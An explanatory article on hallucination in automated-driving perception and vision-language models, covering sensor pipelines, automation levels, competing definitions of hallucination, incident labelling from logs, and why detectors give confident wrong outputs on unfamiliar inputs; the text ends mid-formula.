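# Hallucination in vehicle perception and language models outside their designed scope

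## How a car perceives the road and what its designed scope is

A vehicle with driving automation measures its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, turns the measurements into a description of the road, and uses that description to steer or brake. A hallucination here is a confident model output that the scene gives no basis for, such as a pedestrian on an empty crossing or a red light where there is no signal. The word is more familiar from chatbots that invent facts. Some driving systems now include a model that takes in camera images and produces text or a driving plan, so both uses of the word can apply to the same vehicle. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include real objects that perception misses and information that arrives late.

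Such errors are especially worrying when a car meets something unlike the examples its models learned from, or when it leaves the conditions its maker designed it for. Either can happen without the other.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 28 metres ahead. Three kinds of sensor can detect the pedestrian. A camera records colour and fine detail, and only it can tell a red light from a green one, but it depends on ambient light, and raindrops, grime or ice can cover the lens. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a point cloud, which is a set of points in three dimensions. It works in the dark, though heavy road spray and highly reflective signs can disturb it. Radar measures distance and speed in any lighting and most weather, but captures less detail about shape.

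The robotaxi company Waymo uses all three types of sensor. Waymo (2024) announced a set of 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view reaching up to 500 metres, and Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup where a camera's view is limited. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, but it is uncontroversial that the sensors have different weaknesses, so the car can still have good measurements when one is bad.

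The next step is detection, usually by a neural network that takes the pixels or points of one frame and produces a list of objects. Autoware, an open-source driving software project, publishes its format for this list. According to Autoware's *Perception*, each object has a shape with dimensions (a box, a cylinder or a polygon), a position, a class with a probability, and a separate probability that the object exists. There are twelve fixed classes: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, two labels for things the car can drive over or under, and "unknown". The pedestrian at dusk might be listed as a narrow cylinder 28 metres ahead, with an existence probability of 0.95 and a probability of 0.90 for the class "pedestrian".

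A single frame doesn't show how objects have moved, so a tracker compares the new list with earlier ones, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Autoware's *Perception component design* allows up to twelve detectors to feed the tracker. For each detector, the engineer sets whether the tracker should rely on its estimates of existence probability, size, class and orientation, and whether the detector may start a new track. Another component uses the tracks to keep objects that the detector briefly misses, such as when a lamp post hides the pedestrian. This could also prolong a phantom object, one that the system reports where none exists, once it has gained a track. A prediction step then adds possible future paths, each with its own confidence.

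Two other outputs, the obstacle point cloud and the occupancy grid, do not depend on recognising objects. The obstacle point cloud contains the points that do not belong to the ground. The occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and gives each one a probability that it holds an obstacle; cells hidden from the sensors count as unknown rather than free. Autoware deliberately does not treat grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers or plastic bags as obstacles. A car that stopped for every plastic bag would be close to unusable, but a filter that removes smoke must not also remove a lorry inside the smoke.

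The planner receives the objects, the obstacle points, the grid and the state of the traffic lights, and chooses a path and a speed. It can use the time to collision to make this choice. For crossing traffic, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines this as the distance to the other party's line of movement divided by the car's own speed. Here that is 28 m ÷ 13.9 m/s, or about 2.0 seconds. Braking firmly at 6 m/s² from that speed takes v²/2a, or about 16 metres. The car would cover the remaining 12 metres in less than 0.9 seconds, and detection, tracking, planning and the response of the brakes must all fit into that time. The control software then converts the plan into a braking command, which the actuators carry out.

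In this kind of pipeline, the planner works only from the list, not the picture. An entry for a phantom pedestrian has the same fields as an entry for a real one, so the arithmetic above leads to the same hard stop. Nascimento and colleagues focus on this handover from perception to control because at that point the false entry can carry "the same force and clarity as genuine perceptions". The planner could treat the false entry differently only because of the probabilities attached to it or a conflict with some other output.

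### Who supervises and who copes alone

The level of automation determines who is there to notice a false stop. SAE International, an engineering association, sets out the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe how the "dynamic driving task" is divided between the driver and the car. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

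| Level | While the feature is engaged | When it fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | The feature steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest and supervises | The driver takes over immediately |
| 2, partial automation | The feature steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver takes over immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The system performs the whole driving task | The system asks a person, who must be ready, to take over |
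| 4, high automation | The system performs the whole driving task within set conditions | The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop itself |
| 5, full automation | The system performs the whole driving task wherever a person could reasonably drive | The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop itself |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems at Level 2 and below assist a driver, who must supervise throughout, even with both hands off the wheel. In October 2026, the carmaker Stellantis and the software company Wayve showed such a system, with supervised door-to-door driving in prototypes of a small Fiat and a Maserati (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Level 3 is still arriving in some places. Volkswagen's Chinese group has a permit to test it in Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test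 permit in China, eyes 2027*). Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, match the standard's example of Level 4, a ride-hailing service inside a fixed area. According to slides by Waymo, they had driven more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025.

At Level 2, the human driver is nominally the safeguard against a hallucination. SAE International assigns roles according to the system's design rather than the driver's conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. That driver may not notice a phantom object in time, and Nascimento and colleagues cite slow responses and fading vigilance as known weaknesses of human backup. In a driverless car, no one can overrule the system within two seconds, so the system must contain its own checks.

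Under the standard, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can move between levels during a trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. A car with no driving automation in the standard's sense can therefore still brake for something that is not there.

### Designed scope, fallback and the minimal risk condition

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions its maker specifically designed it for. The European Commission includes in the ODD limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Designed scope is slightly broader and covers the conditions and object types for which engineers specified, trained and tested a model or a driving system. The ODD is the written description of this scope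 for the whole vehicle.

The narrow ODD for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a designated area, shows how specific such a document can be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the car to 30 km/h and, in normal use, allows the feature to start and stop only in a parking space or a marked handover area. The manufacturer must also specify the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to, which gives the approval authority a perception limit to test. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left the ODD, the trip may continue provided the car then confirms that it is inside.

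Fallback is the response when the system can no longer do its share of the driving, because something has failed or the car has left its ODD. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO edition of the SAE text, gives examples. A Level 3 system that loses a radar prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and slows down while continuing to drive for several seconds. A Level 4 car with a serious failure switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

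The Level 4 car has then reached a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. The car can reach this condition without leaving its lane. A UN guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, gives stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder as possible end states, both with the parking brake on.

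The draft UN regulation on automated driving requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

Under these definitions, fallback begins with a failure or an exit from the ODD, but a false perception need not involve either. The object list can contain a pedestrian who does not exist while every component works as built and the road is within the ODD. The fallback then does not start unless some further check catches the error. The European Commission lists false and missed detections, along with fog, shadows and misuse, among the hazards that arise without any system fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) also addresses risks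 from insufficient model outputs as well as from broken hardware.

### Unfamiliar inputs and confidence

A perception model learns from examples, typically images or point clouds in which people or other software have marked the objects. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples came from, along with how common each kind was. An input that resembles the examples is in-distribution, and one that doesn't is out-of-distribution (OoD). The two have no sharp boundary, so anyone designing a check for OoD inputs has to choose one.

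An input can be unfamiliar because it contains a new kind of object, such as a sofa lying across a motorway lane when the training data contained no sofas. The detector may have no specific class for it, so the best available answer is "unknown" or "hazard". A detector without these general classes can only mislabel the sofa or leave it out. An input can also be unfamiliar because a known object appears in strange conditions, such as a cyclist behind heavy spray. The model has learned the correct label, but the spray changes the sensor data. Training on more pictures of cyclists in spray may well help with this second problem, but it will not help the detector identify the sofa.

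A motorway ODD that permits rain includes the spray, and it also includes the sofa, since furniture cannot reliably be kept off the road. Conversely, a model may have been trained on thousands of snowy images although the maker does not yet allow the car to drive in snow. A car can monitor its location, its speed and the weather and still fail to detect that the object in front of it is new. A large fleet also meets rare events often. Waymo, whose fleet covers millions of miles a week, reports regularly encountering "one-in-a-million events".

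Confidence is the number a model attaches to an output. In Autoware's messages, class probabilities and traffic-light confidences run from 0.0 to 1.0, according to the documentation for ROS, a widely used set of robotics software. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 90% of outputs with that score are right, and a check on familiar data doesn't guarantee the same for unfamiliar data. Existence and class probabilities also measure different things. A high existence probability with a low class probability means roughly that something is there but its type is unclear, which is a sensible output for a sofa on the road and enough reason to slow down.

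### Where vision-language models now sit

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text or, in some vehicles, driving plans. Its appeal is its general knowledge. A detector with twelve classes has no class for "the car ahead is on fire", but a VLM trained on a large part of the internet has probably been trained on many examples of burning cars.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a fast part, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features, and a slower part called the Driving VLM. Waymo trained the VLM using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, the fast part may find the lane clear, while the VLM can add a signal to turn round or take another route. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates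 the car's own path. The full models are too big to run on a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. A separate onboard layer verifies the resulting paths before the car follows them.

So the VLM here describes the scene and influences the plan but does not control the car alone. Research systems give the model more control. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 set of slides by Vanhoucke, describes EMMA, a Gemini-based model that takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion written as text, and outputs the points the car should drive through. The slides also show a task closer to that of a cabin assistant, which answers questions from people in the car. When asked whether parking is allowed at a certain spot on a Wednesday at four, the model replies that it is, for up to an hour. A wrong answer to that question would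 not affect the steering, but the driver may well be fined.

General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for any of this so far. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo*, describes three researchers who connected leading language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive through a course of cones in a car park. The car advanced in short lurches. The experiment took place at very low speed and has little bearing on a VLM that specialists have trained for driving and placed beside a fast perception system. But the specialised design can also fail. If the VLM signals a fire where there is none, the car may turn away from a clear road, and anyone checking the object list will find no phantom box.

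## Deciding whether an error is a hallucination

Suppose a car's log records a pedestrian at a crossing that the video shows was empty. The entry is uncontroversially a phantom object, but whether it is also a hallucination depends on which definition is used. The definition also affects reported rates, because a hallucination rate that includes missed pedestrians isn't comparable with one that excludes them.

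### Four uses of the word

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" for confident but nonsensical outputs on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning objects outside all the classes the detector learned. They liken these outputs to type errors in a computer program, where the syntax is correct but the meaning is wrong. For example, a box around a camel with the label "car" and a score of 0.9 is a well-formed output, but the label is wrong.

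Their count uses test images that contain no object of any known class. The detector draws boxes on an image I, and an OoD detector g gives each box b a score for unfamiliarity. Boxes that score at or above a threshold τ get the label "OoD", and every remaining box is an error:

hallucinations in I = number of boxes b with g(b, I) < τ

If the detector draws three boxes and the OoD detector flags one, the other two count as hallucinations. Nobody has to judge each box, because the image contains no known objects. But if the makers of the test set overlooked a car in the background, a correct detection of that car also counts as a hallucination. Wu and colleagues found such cars in widely used test sets. They also say that hallucination can arise on familiar inputs, so their restriction to OoD inputs is mainly a choice of research topic.

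Nascimento and colleagues take their definition of hallucination from psychology, where it means a perception that has no corresponding stimulus in the environment but is as forceful and clear as a real one. In a car, a phantom object has the same force as a real one because its entry in the object list looks like any other.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, uses "hallucination" to mean a false detection. The trucking magazine Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) paraphrases this as cars "seeing things that are not there". Her study of robotaxi crashes puts failures to detect an object in a separate category.

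In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can check their own descriptions of traffic scenes. In the abstract, "hallucination" covers both inventing a road user and missing a real one. Later, it covers only describing things that are not in the image, and omissions are called "overlooks". Anyone who quotes a rate from the paper has to say which meaning it uses.

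*RoadscapesQA* (2026), a newer benchmark for VLMs on Indian roads, treats a wrong count as a hallucination only when it is too high. If a picture shows three cars, the answer "four" is a hallucination but "two" is not. For free descriptions, the benchmark compares the model's sentence with a reference sentence and flags the answer when their similarity in meaning falls below a threshold. This test can also flag a description that is merely incomplete, so the benchmark may treat omissions as hallucinations in descriptions but not in counts.

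### Missed objects and late information

Nascimento and colleagues inject six types of error into their simulations and call them all hallucinations: phantom vehicles, missed vehicles, a blind region, two kinds of drift in position, and latency. The psychological definition does not cover all of these. A missed vehicle is a stimulus without a perception, which is the reverse of the definition. With latency, a correct description arrives too late. The two latency settings delay the information by about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds, during which a car at 54 km/h moves 4.4 or 8.7 metres.

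Position errors and delays can partly count as hallucinations. If the system places a car 8.7 metres behind its true position, it reports a phantom car there and misses the real one. Only the phantom fits the definition of a hallucination, so an error that simply omits an object does not count as one.

The better argument for including omissions is that a planner acts on empty road as well as on objects. If the crossing ahead is clear, the car keeps its speed. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that aims to reduce "false positives in free space detection" by driving only where two separate channels both detect free space. In these terms, missing a pedestrian can cause a false detection of free road.

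However, counting phantom objects and missed objects as one kind of error hides the trade-off between them. Suppose a detector produces ten phantoms and misses two real objects on a test drive. An engineer raises the confidence threshold, and on the same drive the detector produces four phantoms and misses eight objects. The combined count is twelve both times, though the second setting is probably far more dangerous to pedestrians. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues themselves consider the errors unequal, since an invented road user makes the car slow down needlessly while an overlooked one can lead to disaster.

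One reasonable approach is to look at what the system output. If an occupancy grid marks a cell as free with high confidence while a pedestrian stands in it, the error is a hallucination, because the output is confident and has no basis in the scene. The same is true if a VLM answers "no" when asked whether anyone is on an occupied crossing. If the grid marks the cell as unknown, or the object list has no entry there, the error is only a missed object. A planner that then treats every gap in the list as clear road has a separate problem, which a better detector would only partly solve.

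### Five cases

The table applies the four uses of "hallucination" to the same errors. Cummings discusses the shadow, Wu and colleagues the camel, and Nascimento and colleagues the fly. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and some are arguable.

| Case | Wu and colleagues | Nascimento and colleagues | Cummings | Mahawatta Dona and colleagues | Engineering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
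| Shadow read as an obstacle | Only if the shadow is unlike the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reported as a road user | False positive |
| Camel labelled as a car | Yes | Yes, as a wrong label | Unclear, since something is there | Yes, since no car is there | Misclassification |
| Unseen pedestrian | No | Yes by their list of types, no by their definition | No | Yes in the abstract, no in the analysis | False negative |
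| Fly on the lens rendered as a giant obstacle | Only if the detector gives it a known class | Yes | Yes | No, if the model reports a fly and the image is the reference | False positive |
| Person pictured on a billboard, reported as a pedestrian | Probably not, since people are a familiar class | Yes | Yes | No against the image, yes against the road | False positive |

Whether misreading a shadow counts as a hallucination depends on the word "corresponding" in the psychological definition. A shadow on the asphalt is a real stimulus, and psychologists would usually call a misreading of it an illusion. But if any light that reaches the lens counted as a corresponding stimulus, almost nothing a camera system reports could be a hallucination. For the definition to be useful in a car, the corresponding stimulus has to be an object of the kind reported. That reading also explains why Nascimento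 and colleagues classify confusion between classes as phantom perception.

When the system labels the camel a car, it detects a real object but misidentifies it. The vehicle should brake under either label if the animal blocks the lane. The label matters more for the prediction step, because a camel may move, unlike a parked car. If the detector has an "animal" class, as Autoware's does, the usual scoring method counts this mistake twice, as a false positive for "car" and a false negative for "animal". It is more informative to record that the object was real and the label had no basis.

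Whether an output counts as an error can depend on what it is compared with. In the fly example from Nascimento and colleagues, an insect lands on a rear camera, and the software that builds a 360-degree view of the surroundings puts a giant fly into it. The fly exists and the camera recorded it faithfully, but its size and place in the view are wrong. Likewise, "there is a person" is a defensible description of a photograph that includes a billboard showing a person, but it is false as a description of who is standing in the street. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had people judge each sentence against the image, which is sensible for testing captions, but a car's output has to be judged against the actual road.

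Labels can also make hallucinations hard to identify. When Mahawatta Dona and colleagues compared the models' sentences with the dataset's labels, they found no false positives, even though one model repeatedly invented parking meters and fire hydrants. The labels covered only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, so the comparison could not expose an invented hydrant. A hallucination rate therefore needs to come with a list of the kinds of error its reference could detect. The study's human judges agreed with each other between 50% and 80% of the time, partly because some called a vehicle a "truck" and others called it a "car".

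### The engineering terms

A false positive is a detection with no matching object, a false negative is an object with no matching detection, and a misclassification is a match with the wrong class. These terms describe how one output compares with one reference, not why the error happened or what the car did next.

Safety engineers have terms for those further steps. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as its makers built it to, but that isn't good enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that such a "functional insufficiency" can be an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation, and that it may cause dangerous behaviour only under a particular "triggering condition". The resulting error inside the system is an "output insufficiency". According to Fu and colleagues, this includes ghost objects,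 missed objects and wrong predictions.

In the shadow example, the chain might start with low sun throwing a bridge's shadow across the lane (the triggering condition). The detector cannot reliably tell dark patches from solid objects (the functional insufficiency), so an obstacle appears in the object list (the output insufficiency) and the car brakes hard in front of following traffic. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the same kind of chain with a false negative as the erroneous output, so the framework covers missed objects as well as phantom ones.

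The billboard error could instead come from an incomplete requirement, if nobody specified what the car should do about pictures of people. If a flipped bit in memory puts a phantom vehicle into the list, the error falls under ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 excludes it. ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, such as an attacker creating a phantom by shining a laser at the lidar. The fly is probably within its scope, because the camera works as built and insects are part of the environment.

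"Output insufficiency" thus includes omissions and bad predictions, which hallucination does not, but it excludes hallucinations caused by faults or attacks.

### Does the word name a cause?

Nascimento and colleagues define hallucinations only by their effect on what reaches the control software, whichever component is at fault, so that the same test works on cars with different sensors and models. They also list several possible causes for the same symptom. A missed detection, for example, may come from a model that generalises poorly, a degraded image or components that are out of sync.

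Cummings goes further. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Deep View, she said that hallucination in computer vision is the same problem as in generative AI and a "guaranteed outcome" of it. Her main example is that engineers do not know how to make vision systems reliably handle the rotating lights on police cars and fire engines. She concludes that companies should predict where errors will occur and manage the risk, for instance by having the car pull over until the emergency vehicle has gone. PSW Science's *The 2,486th Meeting of the Society* (2023) records an earlier lecture in which she linked hallucinations to unforeseen scenarios, which is close to how Wu and colleagues use the term.

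Her advice about emergency vehicles is sound even if her diagnosis is incomplete. She is right that a detector and a chatbot can each produce a well-formed answer that nothing supports, and more careful programming around the model will not remove that tendency. But a car can compare a camera detection with lidar returns from the same spot almost immediately, while a chatbot usually has no second measurement of the fact it has made up. And although all vision models hallucinate, a given stop may have had another cause.

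Phantom braking is the error most easily misclassified as a hallucination. Land Line defines it as braking because the vehicle sees something that is not there, so the definition already includes a cause. But Cummings herself, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, described it as hard braking for no obvious reason and called the cause "still a mystery". If every unexplained stop counts as a hallucination, the number of stops can't be used as evidence of how often cars hallucinate.

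So the word "hallucination" is most useful as the name of an effect. Unlike "false positive", it conveys confidence, which distinguishes a phantom object scored at 0.95 that causes an emergency stop from one scored at 0.3 that the planner ignores. It also works for free text, which has no bounding boxes to match. It does not specify whether the error concerned existence, class, position or timing, or where the error came from, so an incident report needs separate fields for those.

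### Labelling an incident from logs

The most useful logs contain the raw sensor data, the object list with its probabilities, the planner's inputs and decisions, the timestamps and any fault codes. Outsiders often have less data. Fu and colleagues used public videos to compare the road with the picture on the car's display. They could spot a traffic-light pole that was missing from the display. But a display may leave out things the system has detected, so a label based on one should be provisional.

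1. Find the output that the planner acted on. If the car braked although every object, free area and signal in its input was correct, record a prediction, planning or control error and stop here.
2. Establish what was on the road, using evidence that does not depend on the model under suspicion, such as raw video, lidar points or a visit to the site. If the evidence cannot settle it, write "undetermined".
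3. Compare the output with the road at the time of measurement, and again at the time the planner used it. A match at the first time and a mismatch at the second points to latency.
4. Name the error in plain terms: phantom object, wrong class, wrong position, late information, missed object or false report of free space.
5. Record the confidence of the output and the threshold that applied to it. Keep existence and class probabilities apart.
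6. Add the label "hallucination" if the output was confident and the scene gave no basis for it. For a wrong class or position, state which part of the output had no basis.
7. Record the cause separately, with the evidence for it: a fault, an attack, a dirty lens, an unfamiliar input or a limit of the model on familiar ones. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry.

Fault codes are unlikely to settle the last step. Fu and colleagues found that, in reports to California's vehicle authority for 2021, functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements (when automated driving ended and a person took over) as faults did.

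Two crashes that Cummings describes in IEEE Spectrum show how the procedure separates cases. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn, and an oncoming car hit it. The system had predicted that the oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The other car was real and the error was in the prediction, so the procedure ends at step 1, even though from outside the stop could have looked like braking for an object that wasn't there.

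In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that detected the bus correctly. The error is a wrong position at step 4, rather than a phantom or a missed object, because the bus was in the system's description of the road. If the model was confident, the label at step 6 applies only to the position. The cause field would list the unfamiliar type of bus and the decision to discard the lidar data, which need different repairs.

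## Why unfamiliar inputs produce confident wrong outputs

A detector with no suitable class for the sofa on the motorway may mislabel or miss it because of how engineers build and train these models. Its confidence score gives little warning of either error. Lidar and radar can also return measurements that look like an object when none is there.

### Softmax and the fixed list of classes

The simplest case is a classifier, which receives a picture of one object and chooses a class from a fixed list. Its last layer computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

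p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Here s(k) is the score for class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose the classes are car, truck and pedestrian, and a picture of the sofa gets the scores 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to about 407.1, so the probability of "car" is 99.1%. Doubling every number in the last layer would double the scores to 12, 2 and 0 and raise the probability to over 99.99%, without adding any information about the object.

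The softmax result depends only on the differences between the scores, so it does not show whether all of them are low. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 also give 99.1% for "car", even if such low scores mean that the picture resembles none of the three classes.

The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so the model cannot output "none of these". The closest it can get is 33.3% for each class. It isn't trained to do this for a sofa, because every training picture shows something on the list and training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 100%.

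One remedy is to reject any picture whose highest probability is below a threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helps somewhat but does not solve the problem of "fooling images", which get high scores although people can recognise nothing in them. Many newer detectors instead compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 100% and can all be low at once. But the model may still give a sofa a score of 6 for one of those classes, which becomes a probability of 99.8%.

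### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from their training data. A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

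If we multiply any input x by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because there are finitely many regions. The score for class k is then α(v(k)·x) + a(k), where v(k) and a(k) are that region's weights and constant for the class. As α grows, the score of the class with the largest v(k)·x rises relative to the others, so its softmax probability approaches 100%. If the constants are zero and the three values of v(k)·x are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, then α = 10 gives the scores 6, 1 and 0 from the sofa example, and α = 20 gives 12, 2 and 0.

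The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region, a very mild condition. Hein and colleagues also tested it by scaling up images of random noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 8.1.

A camera cannot produce such an input, because pixel values have a fixed range, typically 0 to 255, and multiplying them by 8.1 takes many of them outside it. So the theorem does not directly apply to camera images, as its authors point out. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still assigned more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images. Confident errors therefore also occur within the valid range, although harsh random noise does not resemble a typical road scene.

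Their measurements on real photographs are more relevant. The CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability averaged 94.9% on familiar test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects. With ten classes, complete uncertainty should give each class a probability of 10%. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. The networks and images were small, so the exact figures do not carry over to a modern car.

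Hein and colleagues then retrained the network to have low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise and to 26.3% on house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the training data. Like the retraining, this method addresses distant inputs, but a photograph of a sofa on a motorway isn't very distant in this sense, because the asphalt, the light and the camera are all familiar.

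### Unknown objects with familiar features

Just before a network computes class scores, it computes a set of features, which are numbers that depend on patterns such as wheels, legs or a horizontal edge. Each class score is a weighted sum of these features. An unknown object with patterns weighted heavily for a known class will therefore get a high score for that class.

Suppose a network has learned to recognize horses but was never trained on zebras. A zebra's legs, mane and head add to the score for "horse" much as a real horse's would. The stripes could reveal the difference, but they may have almost no weight if they never helped to separate the training classes. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this the attenuation hypothesis, in which small weights learned in training suppress information that could have separated known classes from unknown ones. Its method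 uses the suppressed information and outperformed earlier methods on several network designs, which suggests that at least some of that information was still in the network. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how object detectors are affected by an unknown object's similarity to the classes they were trained on. They collected test images of unknown objects and checked by hand that no known class appeared in them. For detectors trained on 20 everyday classes, they separated images with similar unknowns, such as zebras and foxes, from images with dissimilar ones. They also tested detectors trained on driving images, for which the unknown objects were even less similar. The table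 gives the results for one detector, YOLOv8, using its class probability to check for unfamiliar objects. The last column is the remainder.

| Training data and unknown objects | Labelled as a known class | Flagged as unknown | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday classes, similar unknowns | 32.3% | 11.0% | about 57% |
| Everyday classes, dissimilar unknowns | 18.7% | 5.7% | about 76% |
| Driving classes, very dissimilar unknowns | 4.6% | 1.0% | about 94% |

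The last row changes the training data as well as the similarity, and the test pictures are ordinary photographs rather than views from a car. But the first two rows alone show that the objects most like known ones cause the most confident mislabelling, while the detector mostly fails to detect the others. A low rate of wrong labels on strange objects is therefore not reassuring by itself, because the detector may be missing those objects entirely.

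### How detectors learn to ignore things

A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so it evaluates many candidate regions in each image. Some designs first give each region an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object. They may then multiply this score by the class probability, so an objectness of 0.95 and a class probability of 0.99 give a final score of 0.94. Other designs add "background" to the list of classes, or treat a region as background if it scores low for every class. In each case, the detector discards regions that score below a threshold.

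The background examples come from the same training images as the objects. Suppose some of those images show a sofa on the pavement. The annotators leave it unmarked because furniture isn't on their list, and training then treats it as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) write in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that detectors "explicitly learn not to detect unlabeled object classes". In practice, objectness measures resemblance to labelled objects. If the detector draws no box around a sofa, an OoD detector that scores boxes can't flag it.

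Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on ordinary street scenes and tested it on images of unusual objects on or near roads. Any box that matched the unusual object counted as a success, whatever its label. On RoadObstacle, a set with small objects scattered across the road, the detector found 142 of 557, or 25.5%. On LostAndFound, another set of road hazards, it found 28.7%. On RoadAnomaly, a more varied set of pictures from the web, it found 60.9% but also produced 6,772 surplus boxes. The test counted every box as a detection of something unusual, so the surplus could include correct boxes around ordinary cars and is not a count of phantom objects.

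When the researchers added a class for unusual objects and trained the same type of detector on synthetic examples of them, it found 85.2% of the objects in RoadObstacle. The test images had not changed, so they must have contained enough information to find most of the objects the original detector missed.

### Calibration on familiar data

Calibration, the match between a detector's scores and how often it is right, depends on which objects are in the scene. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes on familiar roads a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are correct. On another road, it produces 100 boxes with the same score and accuracy, plus 50 more at 0.9 around unfamiliar objects, all with wrong labels. Now 90 of the 150 boxes are correct, or 60%, although the detector has not changed. No specific class label can be right for an object outside the detector's list of classes, so any confidence in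 one is too high.

A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 6, 1 and 0 become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the first probability falls from 99.1% to 88.3%. Engineers choose T so that the probabilities are right on average for a set of familiar images. But T is the same for every image, so if a sofa and a car both get the scores 6, 1 and 0, both end up at 88.3%.

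*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, explains that a detector may be overconfident about wrong boxes or underconfident about correct ones, and that this can vary by class, object size and part of the image. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the problem for detectors that produce three-dimensional boxes. It adjusts the calibration according to how densely the training data covers similar features, so the correction can differ between a common object and a rare one. The paper reports better results than the usual methods on both familiar and shifted data.

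A recent weather experiment shows the underconfident direction. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took an existing camera detector, left its weights unchanged and varied only the score threshold. They aimed to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. For n calibration images with an average missed share R, their rule selects the highest threshold that satisfies

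[n/(n + 1)] × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

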